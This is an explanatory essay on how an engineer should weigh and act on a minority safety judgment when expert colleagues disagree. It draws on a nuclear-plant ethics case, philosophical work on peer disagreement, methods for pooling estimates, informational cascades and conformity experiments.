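# Acting on a Minority Safety Judgment Against the Consensus of Expert Colleagues

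## What it means to hold a minority safety judgment

A minority safety judgment is an assessment of risk that most colleagues with the relevant expertise reject. For example, an engineer may think a system is dangerous when colleagues who have similar training and know the same system think it is fine. She may have seen something they missed, or she may be mistaken. Acting on the judgment can be expensive, cause delays and end a career, but keeping quiet can lead to deaths. This problem has long existed in nuclear power and spaceflight, and it now arises among AI researchers, who differ widely in their estimates of how dangerous their own work is.

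*Dissent About Nuclear Safety* (Pritchard, 1992), a fictional case written for teaching engineering ethics, shows how the problem looks from inside a meeting. Alison Turner manages a department at a large commercial nuclear plant and sits on its safety review committee, which approves design changes, procedural changes and submissions to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The day before the meeting, routine tests found weak cooling-water flow in one of the plant's containment spray heat exchangers, part of a system used only after an accident. The generating unit had just returned from two months of repairs, and its second exchanger gave similar results. The two exchangers in the plant's other unit are also running below full capacity. The likely cause is sand from the lake.

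The plant's engineers have concluded that the flow is slightly below the minimum the plant's licence requires. They think the plant can keep running anyway, and the licensing department has drafted a document called a Justification for Continued Operation to make this case to the NRC. The committee has to decide whether to approve the document.

Alison hesitates over the engineers' assumption that the exchangers still have 95% of their original capacity to transfer heat. The engineers concluded that this would be enough. But the rules also require the plant to plan for an accident in which one exchanger fails, and the draft doesn't address whether the plant could manage the heat in that event. Alison doesn't know that it couldn't, but she has found a gap in the analysis.

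Alison is the least senior of the seven members present. The chair, Rich Robinson, opens by warning that repairs might take a couple of weeks and cost millions, and adds that the document seems fine. Brad Louks and Joe Carpello agree at once. When Alison raises her doubt, Louks replies that no commercial plant he knows of has ever had to use its spray system, and that many plants don't have one. Carpello mentions the company's safety record. Only Mark Reynolds takes up her point, saying that the missing calculation would take perhaps three hours and that it is 1:30 in the afternoon. Nobody follows this up. Robinson calls a vote, the others approve, and Alison votes last. A single No would not block approval, but the committee has never acted without unanimity.

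### Overruled by managers, or outnumbered by peers

People often confuse the situation of a lone expert whose peers think she is wrong with that of an engineer whose managers are pressuring her, but the two call for quite different reasoning.

A minority safety judgment is a risk assessment that the holder's fellow engineers disagree with. It differs from an overruled judgment, which someone with authority sets aside whether or not technical colleagues share it. In the clearest cases of overruling, the engineers largely agree with each other and the managers decide against them. For example, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, engineers at the contractor Thiokol kept opposing the shuttle's launch after their management had changed its position.

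The difference matters because it affects what the dissenter learns from being opposed. An engineer whose managers overrule her learns something about budgets and schedules, but not much about the hardware. If her fellow engineers back her, she has grounds for more confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) makes the general point that if the disagreement of many peers should probably lower one's confidence, their agreement should probably raise it, provided they were more confident than one was oneself. By the same reasoning, an engineer who stands alone among engineers should probably be less confident, because colleagues who know the machinery have looked and are not worried.

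Alison's case has some of both. The Online Ethics Center publishes the case, *Dissent About Nuclear Safety*, with five commentaries by John B. Dilworth, Joseph Ellin, Kenneth L. Carper, Lea P. Stewart and Michael Rabins, and much of what they write concerns pressure. Ellin thinks the committee exists partly to give cover to decisions that management wants. Stewart objects that the company asks the same people to judge as both engineers and managers. Carper thinks the chair and two strong personalities are steering the group, and that others besides Alison have doubts they keep to themselves. If he is right, Alison can learn very little about the heat exchangers from the votes for approval.

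But Ellin also considers that Alison may be inexperienced and worrying about a backup system failure too remote to take seriously. Two engineering departments did extensive analysis before the meeting. One way to tell is to imagine Robinson asking each member privately, without mentioning money, whether the missing calculation matters. If most say yes, Alison has allies and the problem is the chair. She holds a minority judgment if most say no and can explain why.

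Formal labels don't always distinguish disagreement with colleagues from disagreement with management. NRC staff can contest an established agency position by filing a differing professional opinion. An earlier edition of the NRC directive on these opinions listed disagreement with a staff view separately from disagreement with a management decision. The glossary in the current directive (NRC, 2023) has one definition, which covers any view that differs from an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy issue. So you can't tell from the label alone whether the other engineers agreed with the person who filed the opinion.

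The minority judgment is the harder of the two, and it is the subject here.

### Credences, peers and false alarms

"Alison thinks it's unsafe" could mean that she expects a disaster or that she has a nagging doubt. Credences make the difference explicit. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, defines them as numerical degrees of confidence, conventionally from 0 to 1, so a credence of 0.1 is 10% confidence. On the standard theory, a rational person's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1, so an engineer who gives a 10% chance of failure gives a 90% chance that the system works. People can therefore disagree sharply about safety even when they all expect the system to work.

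An epistemic peer is someone with about the same evidence on a given question and the same ability to judge it. Philosophers sometimes use a stricter definition, such as Thomas Kelly's, which King (2012) quotes in *Disagreement*. On Kelly's definition, peers are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. King argues that hardly anyone meets this standard on a question of any complexity. To show what it would take, he imagines two philosophers who read the same articles, attend the same conferences and log their reading time to make sure it matches. Engineers on a review committee don't coordinate their preparation in this way.

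The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser standard that fits working life better, on which two people are peers on a question if they are equally likely to get it right, even if one knows more background and the other has spent more time on it. By that standard, Alison might well be the peer of more senior colleagues on the one question that troubles her, but neither she nor they can be sure. Her original opinion is still in question even though perfect peers are rare. King himself thinks a belief comes into question whenever it is unclear who is better placed to judge.

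The terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, the study of how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. The NYU lecture *Signal Detection Theory* introduces them with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. If she reports a tumour that is there, it is a hit; if she fails to report it, it is a miss; and if she reports one that isn't there, it is a false alarm. In safety work, a miss is a real danger that nobody acted on, and a false alarm is a warning of a danger that didn't exist.

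A safety warning can be correct even if no accident follows. In the last part of his case, Pritchard supposes that Alison votes No and that later calculations prove her worry unfounded, because a single exchanger would have been enough. Her warning is then a false alarm. But suppose the calculations show that one exchanger could not cope, and the plant runs anyway for twenty years without an accident. In that case the danger she warned about was real, and the plant was lucky. Anyone who looked only at the accident record would count both warnings as false alarms.

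Someone who often raises false alarms may still have good judgment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two hypothetical people who must say which faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. By signal detection theory's standard measure, they are equally good at telling old faces from new, but the second person says "old" on weaker evidence. Similarly, an engineer known for false alarms may be as good at detecting problems as her quieter colleagues and more willing to speak up.

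How much to trust a warning depends partly on the base rate, which here means the share of systems under review that are dangerous. This base rate and the skill of the person who warns together determine the share of warnings that prove right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. Suppose an engineer as accurate as the first person in the memory test reviews 1,000 systems. If half of them are dangerous, she warns about 500 and is right about 420, which is 84%. If only ten are dangerous and she is just as accurate, she gives about 8 correct warnings and about 158 false ones, so roughly 5% of her warnings are right.

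### Ten engineers and one system

Pritchard's case is easier than most because three hours of arithmetic would probably answer Alison's question. Rabins suggests that she and Reynolds ask to postpone the vote until 4:30. Most dissenters cannot settle the question so quickly, and they have to give something up to be cautious.

In this invented example, ten engineers review a system that is about to go into service. One puts the chance of failure at 10%, and the other nine put it at 1%. All ten agree that a failure would be 120 times as bad as a delay. A delay would give the team time to find and repair any fault, and so would prevent the failure. The engineers disagree only about the probability of failure, and the engineer who estimated 10% has just learned what the other nine think.

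In this example, the dissenter puts the chance of failure at 10% and her colleagues put it at 1%, so nobody expects the system to fail. If it goes into service and works, that provides very little evidence about who was right, because the result favours the colleagues' estimate over hers by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A failure would favour her estimate by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

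When one expert thinks a launch is unsafe and nine colleagues disagree, the nine might have done separate analyses, or they might all have read the same one. The dissenter might have test results that the others haven't seen. She might be able to stop the launch herself, or only to ask for a delay. Each of these differences can change what she ought to do.

### What she has to decide

The engineer should first decide what to believe now, then whether that belief justifies acting, and finally which action to take. The common advice to be brave doesn't address any of these questions.

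Dilworth's commentary helps explain why that is not enough. He divides Alison's situation into facts, regulations, duties and pressures. He considers the duties and pressures simple, since a member of a safety committee must raise the safety problems she knows of and ought to resist the pressures. That leaves the facts and regulations, where he thinks the whole committee, Alison included, has overlooked the bigger problem. The water flow is already below the required minimum, so the plant must tell the NRC, and the NRC must shut it down. If Dilworth is right, Alison could have been courageous about the single-exchanger calculation and still have left the more serious fault unaddressed.

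The question of belief comes first because the other two depend on it. Before the engineer heard from her colleagues, she put the chance of failure at 10%. Now she has nine more estimates from people who also know the system, and she could stay at 10%, drop to 1% or settle somewhere in between. How brave she is has no bearing on how likely the system is to fail, although some philosophers stress the courage of one's convictions at this point and others stress humility. Courage helps against the fear of looking foolish in front of nine people, but ignoring their estimates wouldn't be brave, because those estimates are also evidence.

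Once she has a credence, she has to ask whether it is high enough to act on. That depends on the stakes. A 1% chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic, but a 1% chance of a crash is an excellent reason to ground an airliner. She can't avoid the question by remaining undecided, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for her patient. The doctor can suspend judgment about which is better, but she can't put off the choice, because while she waits the patient is not having surgery. In the same way, an engineer who goes on thinking until launch day has let the launch go ahead. Even a fearless person has to weigh the probability against the harm that acting or not acting could do, and if she gets this wrong, she will stop systems that should run or allow systems that shouldn't.

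Stewart borrows three options for a dissenter from the economist Albert Hirschman: exit, voice and loyalty. For Alison, these mean abstaining, voting No or voting with the group, and each has a drawback. Voting No may hurt her chances of promotion, while voting Yes keeps her on the team but hides her objection. Carper would have her press her objection inside the company for now, but allows that she may someday have to take it outside. An engineer in the invented example could ask for another test, put her objection in writing, refuse to sign, go to a regulator or, if she has the power, halt the launch. Professional codes that require engineers to put public safety first don't specify which of these she should do.

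Pritchard ends by asking whether a No vote would have been wrong if Alison's worry turned out to be unfounded. Rabins thinks a delay would have been justified anyway, because the plant could then include the missing calculation in its submission. That argument is convincing for a three-hour delay, but it would be much weaker for shutting down a power station for two weeks over the same doubt.

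## How far to revise a risk estimate when colleagues disagree

The engineer in the invented example put the chance of failure at 10%, then learned that nine colleagues put it at 1%. Some philosophers, who favour conciliation, think she should move her estimate most of the way towards 1%. Others, who hold steadfast views, think she may keep it close to 10%. They disagree partly about how much weight nine opinions deserve, and partly about whether she may use her own analysis of the system to conclude that her colleagues are wrong.

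### Equal weight

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as one's own. In his main argument, you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch the close finish of a horse race. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is just as confident that Horse B did. If you were entitled to be 70% sure that you were right, then after a long series of such disagreements, without ever learning the results, you would conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge. Elga thinks this is absurd, because all you have done is compare her answers with yours.

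Under this rule, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the question through, had you known the circumstances of the disagreement. If you already expected your friend to be the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, and the day is hot, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. Similarly, an engineer can discount a colleague's judgment if he did his review at the end of a double shift.

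An obvious worry is that equal weight leaves people with no opinions of their own. Thoughtful people disagree about almost everything interesting, so they would seemingly have to suspend judgment on almost everything. And someone with 99 peers would have to treat her own careful work as one hundredth of the answer, so she might as well just poll everyone. Elga accepts the point about the 99 peers, because if they have each worked out a sum independently and all disagree with you, they are almost certainly right.

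He rejects the point about suspending judgment. His example is Ann and Beth, friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about whether people have souls, about the treatment of dying infants and about the place of rights in ethics. So Ann doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is, and the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to move halfway toward Beth's view.

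The engineer mostly cannot avoid revising her estimate that way. She and her colleagues trained in the same discipline and work on the same system, and before this disagreement she presumably trusted them about the valves and the test procedures. Her case is much more like the disagreement about the sum than the one about abortion. It would be different if she had long thought their whole method of estimating failure rates was unsound.

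### Pooling ten estimates

Suppose she does give all ten estimates equal weight. She still needs a formula, and the two most natural ones give different answers.

She could average the probabilities:

- (10% + 9 × 1%) ÷ 10 = 19% ÷ 10 = 1.9%

Or she could average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number.

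- A probability of 10% has odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.1111, and log-odds of −2.197.
- A probability of 1% has odds of 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101, and log-odds of −4.595.
- The average is (−2.197 + 9 × −4.595) ÷ 10 = −4.355.
- Turning this back into odds gives 0.0128, or about 1 to 78, which is a probability of about 1.3%.

The two rules give different results because averaging the probabilities uses the difference between the estimates, while averaging the log-odds uses the ratio of their odds. Her estimate is 9 percentage points above her colleagues' 1%, so the first rule adds a tenth of that gap, or 0.9 points. Her odds are 11 times theirs, so the second multiplies their odds by the tenth root of 11, only about 1.27.

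The gap between the two rules grows when the majority is very confident. If the nine had said 0.01%, the average of the probabilities would still be about 1%, because her 10% alone adds one percentage point to the average, however low the other estimates are. The average of the log-odds would give about 0.02%. For rare disasters, the choice of formula can therefore matter more than any one engineer's opinion.

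Each method can be defended. Averaging the probabilities makes sense if she thinks that only one of the ten estimates is well founded and that each is equally likely to be that one. A one-in-ten chance that the right figure is 10% and a nine-in-ten chance that it is 1% give an estimate of 1.9%. Elga reasons similarly about the horse race.

Averaging the log-odds fits better with how evidence works, because new evidence multiplies odds. Suppose a test then gives a result that is 11 times as likely if the system is faulty. If the engineers average log-odds, they get 12.4% whether they pool their estimates before or after updating on the result. If they average probabilities, the same result gives them 17.6% when they pool before updating and 14.5% when they pool after.

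Neither formula follows from the philosophy. Elga denies that equal weight generally means averaging, and Christensen gives an example in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that shows why. He is 92% confident of something, having held back a little because he knows he makes mistakes. He then learns that a peer who considered the same question is 91% confident. The peer's answer suggests that he didn't make a mistake, so his confidence should rise above 92%, whereas averaging would lower it slightly. Similarly, if the nine engineers had each found separate grounds for reassurance, the right figure could be below 1%. If they had all relied on one report, their opinions would be much weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

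### Judging colleagues without assuming they are wrong

Christensen's version of conciliation includes a principle he calls Independence, which says that in judging how much another person's opinion on a question is worth, one shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind one's own opinion on that question. Under this principle, the engineer can't reason that her colleagues' opinion on the system's danger is worth little because the system is dangerous and they have missed it. The principle doesn't concern whether the colleagues reached their views independently of one another, which is a separate matter. Christensen points out that without some such rule, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts just by noting that they disagree with him.

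In his standard case, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Even most opponents of conciliation agree that neither friend should be much more confident in his own figure than in the other's.

Critics reply with a variation. Suppose I do the sum on paper, check it, repeat it several times on a calculator and get $43 every time. My friend says she has been just as careful and got $45. Most people think I should hardly change my mind, but my only reason seems to be that I know the answer is $43, and Independence rules out using that reason.

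Christensen gives another reason. Two people who both check a simple sum that carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. One of us may be joking, drunk or only pretending to check. I can rule out most of these for myself, but not for my friend. I could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so I am not assuming that my own sum is correct. In the ordinary mental arithmetic case, the likely explanation is a slip, and I can't rule out having made one.

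By this test, the engineer may keep her estimate if she spent a month on the analysis and the others spent an afternoon, or if she got the same result by three different methods and they used one. She may not keep it on the grounds that the others failed to see the danger, since whether there is a danger is what they disagree about. Ten competent people can easily disagree about whether a complex system will fail, so their disagreement doesn't suggest that anyone's judgment is impaired, as it might if they disagreed about a thoroughly checked restaurant bill.

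A more abstract objection is that conciliation undermines itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that able philosophers disagree about the equal weight view. Anyone who accepts the view must therefore become less confident in it, and he argues that its advice then becomes incoherent in a wide range of cases. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that the disagreement had made him significantly less confident in conciliation, though probably not by as much as conciliation requires. This is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to hold without exception, but less serious for a working rule, because engineers can give weight to their colleagues' estimates without being certain of any theory about why they should.

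### Standing firm, and counting the evidence itself

On one steadfast view, which Elga calls the extra weight view, people may favour their own judgment because it is theirs. If the engineer counted herself as three people, for example, averaging the probabilities would give 3.25%. But her colleagues could each do the same, and the horse race argument applies to all of them, so people who disagreed often enough would each become convinced that they were the better judge.

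The right-reasons view avoids this by favouring whoever assessed the evidence correctly. If the evidence supported the engineer's 10%, she may keep it, and the other nine should adopt it. Thomas Kelly once leaned towards a view like this, but *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) rejects its strong form, which would let her ignore the nine completely. Kelly imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, so that they don't influence each other, and each says it is unsound. Although the proof is correct, Kelly thinks she should become less confident, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes, and the verdicts are evidence that she has made one here.

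Steadfast philosophers can answer that the same evidence may support more than one reasonable opinion. If 70% and slightly less than 70% are both reasonable, two people who hold those credences and know this don't need to move toward each other. Kelly finds this plausible, though his case doesn't depend on it. It seems a good defence of small differences, but it is much harder to believe that the same test data could make both 1% and 10% reasonable estimates. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of peer disagreement states the general difficulty: a steadfast person either has some special advantage, in which case the others weren't really peers, or is just being dogmatic.

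Kelly holds the total evidence view. The engineer has first-order evidence, such as test results and calculations, and higher-order evidence, which is what she knows about how competent people responded to those results. Kelly thinks her belief should depend on both, and that the equal weight view wrongly discards the first-order evidence once she knows her colleagues' opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some claim, but two peers both misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference gives 0.8, and Kelly doubts that averaging their credences is enough to make this a reasonable belief.

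Christensen agrees that it isn't reasonable, but he doesn't think this counts against conciliation. The two peers responded properly to each other's opinion after mishandling the rest of the evidence. A rule for dealing with disagreement can't be expected to repair every earlier mistake.

The harder problem with Kelly's view is applying it. The engineer should revise her estimate less if she read the data correctly than if she misread it, but both situations feel the same to her. Kelly concedes this and answers that a difference can matter to what she ought to believe even when she can't easily detect it. He may be right, but she still doesn't know how far to revise her estimate.

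Kelly's view is still useful in practice because it focuses on the kind of evidence she has. A proof can justify confidence despite a colleague's doubts, and the closest thing in engineering is a calculation that others can check line by line. If her 10% rests on such a calculation, and nobody has found an error in it, she should revise it less in response to nine unexplained estimates of 1% than Elga's view suggests. If it rests on a feel for the machinery, she has little reason to favor it over the estimates of nine colleagues with similar intuitions. Kelly adds that as the number of peers grows, their opinions outweigh the first-order evidence, provided they reached them independently.

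### Data that the others have not seen

So far the ten engineers have had roughly the same evidence. If the dissenter has data that the others lack, averaging their estimates can be a mistake.

Elga gives the example of someone who trusts a weather forecaster completely but has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%. The cloud-seeder should believe whatever the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% figure.

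In the running example, a single unshared test result could account for the whole disagreement. Suppose the engineer at first agrees with the majority that the chance of failure is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then sees a test result that is 11 times as likely if the system is going to fail as if it isn't. Her odds become 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, so her probability becomes 10%. If that is what happened, her colleagues should go up to 10%, as they would if they knew about the result, and she shouldn't come down to 1.9%.

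So her first duty is to show her nine colleagues the result. This is also the easiest thing she can do, and they can tell her what they make of it far better than she can guess. She also has to find out what they know, because they may have information about the result that she lacks, such as that the sensor was giving false readings all month.

What she should believe afterwards depends on how they respond:

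- If all nine go to 10%, the disagreement is over, and her isolation turns out to have been an accident of who saw which file.
- If four go to 10% and five stay at 1%, the group is evenly split. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log-odds gives about 3.2%.
- If all nine examine the result and stay at 1%, she is back at 1.9% or 1.3%, and with less excuse for holding out than before.

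The last case is why disagreement means something different after she shares her data. Her nine colleagues first estimated 1% without that data, but if they still estimate 1% after seeing it, they have looked at what worried her and were not worried. Kelly draws a similar distinction. When two people have different but equally strong evidence, the combined evidence often supports splitting the difference. He thinks people with the same evidence should also ask which of them has read it correctly.

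### What to believe and what to report

After revising her estimate, the engineer has both her own impression, based on her analysis alone, and an all-things-considered belief, which also takes other people's opinions into account. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them "credence by my lights" and credence all things considered. For example, a person might think a claim is 80% likely by her own lights, but actually believe it is 60% likely after accounting for her peers' opinions.

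Lewis notes that the private impression is usually more helpful to report, even though it isn't what the person believes, because it avoids double counting. Suppose the engineer hears the other nine estimates, sensibly revises hers to 1.9% and gives her manager that figure, while the others still say 1%. The manager averages the ten numbers and gets 1.09%. The majority's opinion has been counted twice, first in her revision and again in the manager's average, so her warning has almost no effect on the result.

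The problem gets worse if everyone is equally conscientious. All ten revise to 1.9% and report it, so the manager sees a team in perfect agreement, which he may even find reassuring. He can't tell that somebody's analysis gave 10%, so he has no reason to ask to see it.

The solution is to report both figures and label them. She could write: "My own analysis gives 10%. Having heard my colleagues, I would put it at about 2%." The manager can use the first figure to pool the estimates and to decide whose work needs another look, and the second is the probability she would bet on. If she gave only the 10%, he would still have the result of her own analysis, but he might think she had ignored her colleagues.

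### Modesty and its limits

Lewis's essay also defends deferring to others in general. He argues that one's own convictions should count for no more than those of any other peer. His reasons are that nothing marks one's own opinion as special from the outside, and that the average of many imperfect measurements is usually more accurate than any single one. He thinks the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which pride themselves on careful reasoning, are not modest enough.

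Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent figure in the rationalist community, takes the other side. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he asks when a person should think that she may be able to do something unusually well. He argues that the answer depends on incentives, because a group of experts can miss something important if none of them would gain by finding or fixing it. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* includes a short summary of his thesis, which is that one should think through such reasons case by case, and that general maxims about how far to trust experts do more harm than good.

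Yudkowsky doesn't recommend contempt for experts. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, *Book review* (2017), describes his book as taking a position between excessive respect for high-status institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. The reviewer adds that people who claim to have spotted an institution's failings should have decent evidence of their own ability. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that building a model of where institutions fail is "a pretty perilous undertaking".

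On Lewis's approach, the engineer should believe a figure between 1.3% and 1.9%, and keep telling people that her own analysis gives 10%. Keeping the two figures separate lets her continue investigating the 10% without believing it. This answers much of the common complaint about modesty, that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred.

On Yudkowsky's approach, she should first ask how much weight her colleagues' 1% estimate deserves. If their job is to find faults and they get credit for it, nine failures to find this one are strong evidence that it isn't there. But if people are blamed for delaying a launch and get no thanks for catching a fault before it causes trouble, the nine may not have looked very hard. This reasoning is compatible with Christensen's principle, since she can assess her colleagues' incentives without assuming that the system is dangerous.

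A story about incentives is easy to invent, and her colleagues could say that she enjoys being the one who sees what others miss. Under equal weight, she gives a 10% chance that her estimate is the well-founded one and a 90% chance that theirs is, which produces the 1.9%. For her to believe in a 5% chance of failure, the story would have to justify raising that 10% to 44%. A general suspicion that organisations dislike bad news can't justify such a change, because it would apply to nearly every review that ends in approval. Knowing that all nine colleagues had copied their figure from the same summary might justify it.

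In the example as it stands, she knows nothing of that kind. Yudkowsky's approach gives her good questions to ask, but until she has some answers, Lewis's figure is the better one to believe.

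## When agreement among experts is weak evidence

Nine estimates of 1% are much weaker evidence if one engineer did the analysis and the other eight read his report than if all nine worked independently. The more closely their errors are correlated, the less their agreement adds.

Averaging people's judgments works best when their errors are unrelated. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), it is uncontroversial that a group's combined judgment is on average better than its members' individual judgments if those are largely unbiased and independent. But when people can see each other's predictions, they make more similar ones, and the group can do worse.

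### Nine colleagues, or fewer than two

Suppose each engineer's estimate misses the truth by a random error, and all the errors have the same variance, σ². If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the average of n estimates has an error variance of σ² ÷ n. But if the engineers share a source, a mistake in it pushes them all the same way, and averaging can't remove it. The correlation between two people's errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average becomes:

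- σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

A smaller number of fully independent people would do just as well. That number is:

- n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, the nine colleagues in the running example count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 people. The dissenter's average is then (10% + 1.8 × 1%) ÷ 2.8, or about 4.2%, instead of 1.9%. Averaging the log-odds gives about 2.3% instead of 1.3%.

| Correlation between the nine | Independent colleagues they are worth | Average including the dissenter |
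|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the group's effective size. Adding people doesn't help much either, because at ρ = 0.5 ninety colleagues count as 1.98 independent people, and no number would count as more than 2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies a more general model and also finds that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

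The 4.2% is only an illustration, because the dissenter rarely knows ρ. She can't infer it from all nine saying 1%, since nine independent engineers would also agree if they were all correct. She would need their past estimates for many systems and a record of which systems failed, but serious failures are too rare to provide much of a record. The calculation also assumes that she is as accurate as each colleague and that her errors are unrelated to theirs.

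Even if the nine colleagues are repeating one opinion, that opinion still counts as much as hers, so her estimate should be 5.5%, as in the bottom row of the table. To return to 10%, she needs a reason to think their shared source is wrong, not just evidence that they all relied on it.

### Copying the people who decided first

People can end up relying on one or two colleagues even when everyone has their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint about which it is, and can see earlier people's decisions but not their hints.

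The first person follows her hint. The second follows his if it agrees with her decision and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, the third person should adopt too, even if her own hint is against it, because two decisions to adopt outweigh one hint. Nobody can then learn anything about her hint from her decision, so the fourth person and everyone after him are in the same position as she was, a pattern called an informational cascade.

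If people can see each other's decisions and each person's own hint is right 75% of the time, the group settles on the correct choice 81% of the time. One person acting on her hint alone would be right 75% of the time, so a thousand people who agree are hardly more reliable than one. If just nine people had voted on their hints without seeing each other's decisions, the majority would have been right about 95% of the time.

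In this model, the group loses most of its information even though nobody is timid and each person draws the right conclusion from what she can see. This happens because people can see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a version in which everyone also sees the earlier hints, and in that version a long enough run of contrary hints changes people's behaviour. Engineers who discuss their reasons are closer to the second version, while cascades are more likely when a reviewer receives a form that six people have already signed.

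The order in which people decide also matters. If the best-informed person goes first in the model, everyone copies him, so the group's decision rests only on his evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least informed to decide first. The committee in Pritchard's nuclear case did roughly the opposite. The chair began by saying the document seemed fine, and the most junior member voted last.

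Because a cascade depends on so few decisions, it is easy to break. In the model, one public hint can be enough to make people start using their own private hints again, even if it is slightly weaker than a private hint. If the public receives an average of ten hints for every thousand people, each as reliable as a private one, the chance of settling on the correct choice rises from 0.81 to 0.98. So a dissenter who circulates one relevant test result may change more minds than she expects.

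### Evidence that never reaches the discussion

Talking doesn't guarantee that colleagues will hear about the test result. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest of each profile was neutral.

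In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, so A looked weak to each of them, although together they had all the good points. The students knew that others in the group might have different information and could have pooled it by telling each other what they had read, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

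Discussion sometimes made things worse. In one version of the split-information groups, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Stasser and Titus think this happened because someone is more likely to mention a fact if several people know it, and because people mainly bring up facts that favour the candidate they already prefer.

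In 25 groups, three members initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another. The fourth member's candidate never won. All seven split-information groups that chose A started with at least two members who favoured him. These were students discussing an imaginary election, so the exact figures won't carry over to a safety review. But an engineer who has seen something the others haven't should probably get a second person to look at it before the meeting.

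Later experiments support the main result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis covers 65 studies of this type. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing information that everyone had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Spending another half-hour discussing a summary that everyone has read is therefore unlikely to improve a decision.

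One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the important facts are harder to uncover. An engineer who really believes the system is dangerous can fill this role without being appointed, but she can expect some of the same conflict.

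### Agreeing in public

Colleagues may also say they agree when they don't. Asch (1955, *Opinions and Social Pressure*) asked groups of male college students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do this task without such pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced the unanimous majority gave its wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

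Beyond three people, the size of the majority mattered little. Students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 31.2% against fifteen. When one other person gave the correct answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level. Errors fell to 9% even when the ally's answers were further from the truth than the majority's. When a truthful ally joined the majority after six trials, the student's errors rose to about the level of students who had never had an ally.

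Replications of the experiment have had mixed results. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports one in Bern, in a study with 210 participants, that found an error rate of 33%. It also cites a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith, in which 44 close replications averaged 25%. However, Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* describes a 1980 British replication by Perrin and Spencer that found almost no conformity. The effect is probably real, but its size seems to depend on who the participants are.

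Safety reviews differ from Asch's experiment because the stakes are high and the answer isn't obvious. When Franzen and Mader paid people for correct answers, the error rate fell to 25%. But in a study of 90 people by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader also describe, a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task, to 15%, and increased it on a difficult one. Following other people can be sensible when a question is hard and the answer matters. But an engineer's vote adds little new evidence if she is following her colleagues, whether for that reason or just to avoid embarrassment.

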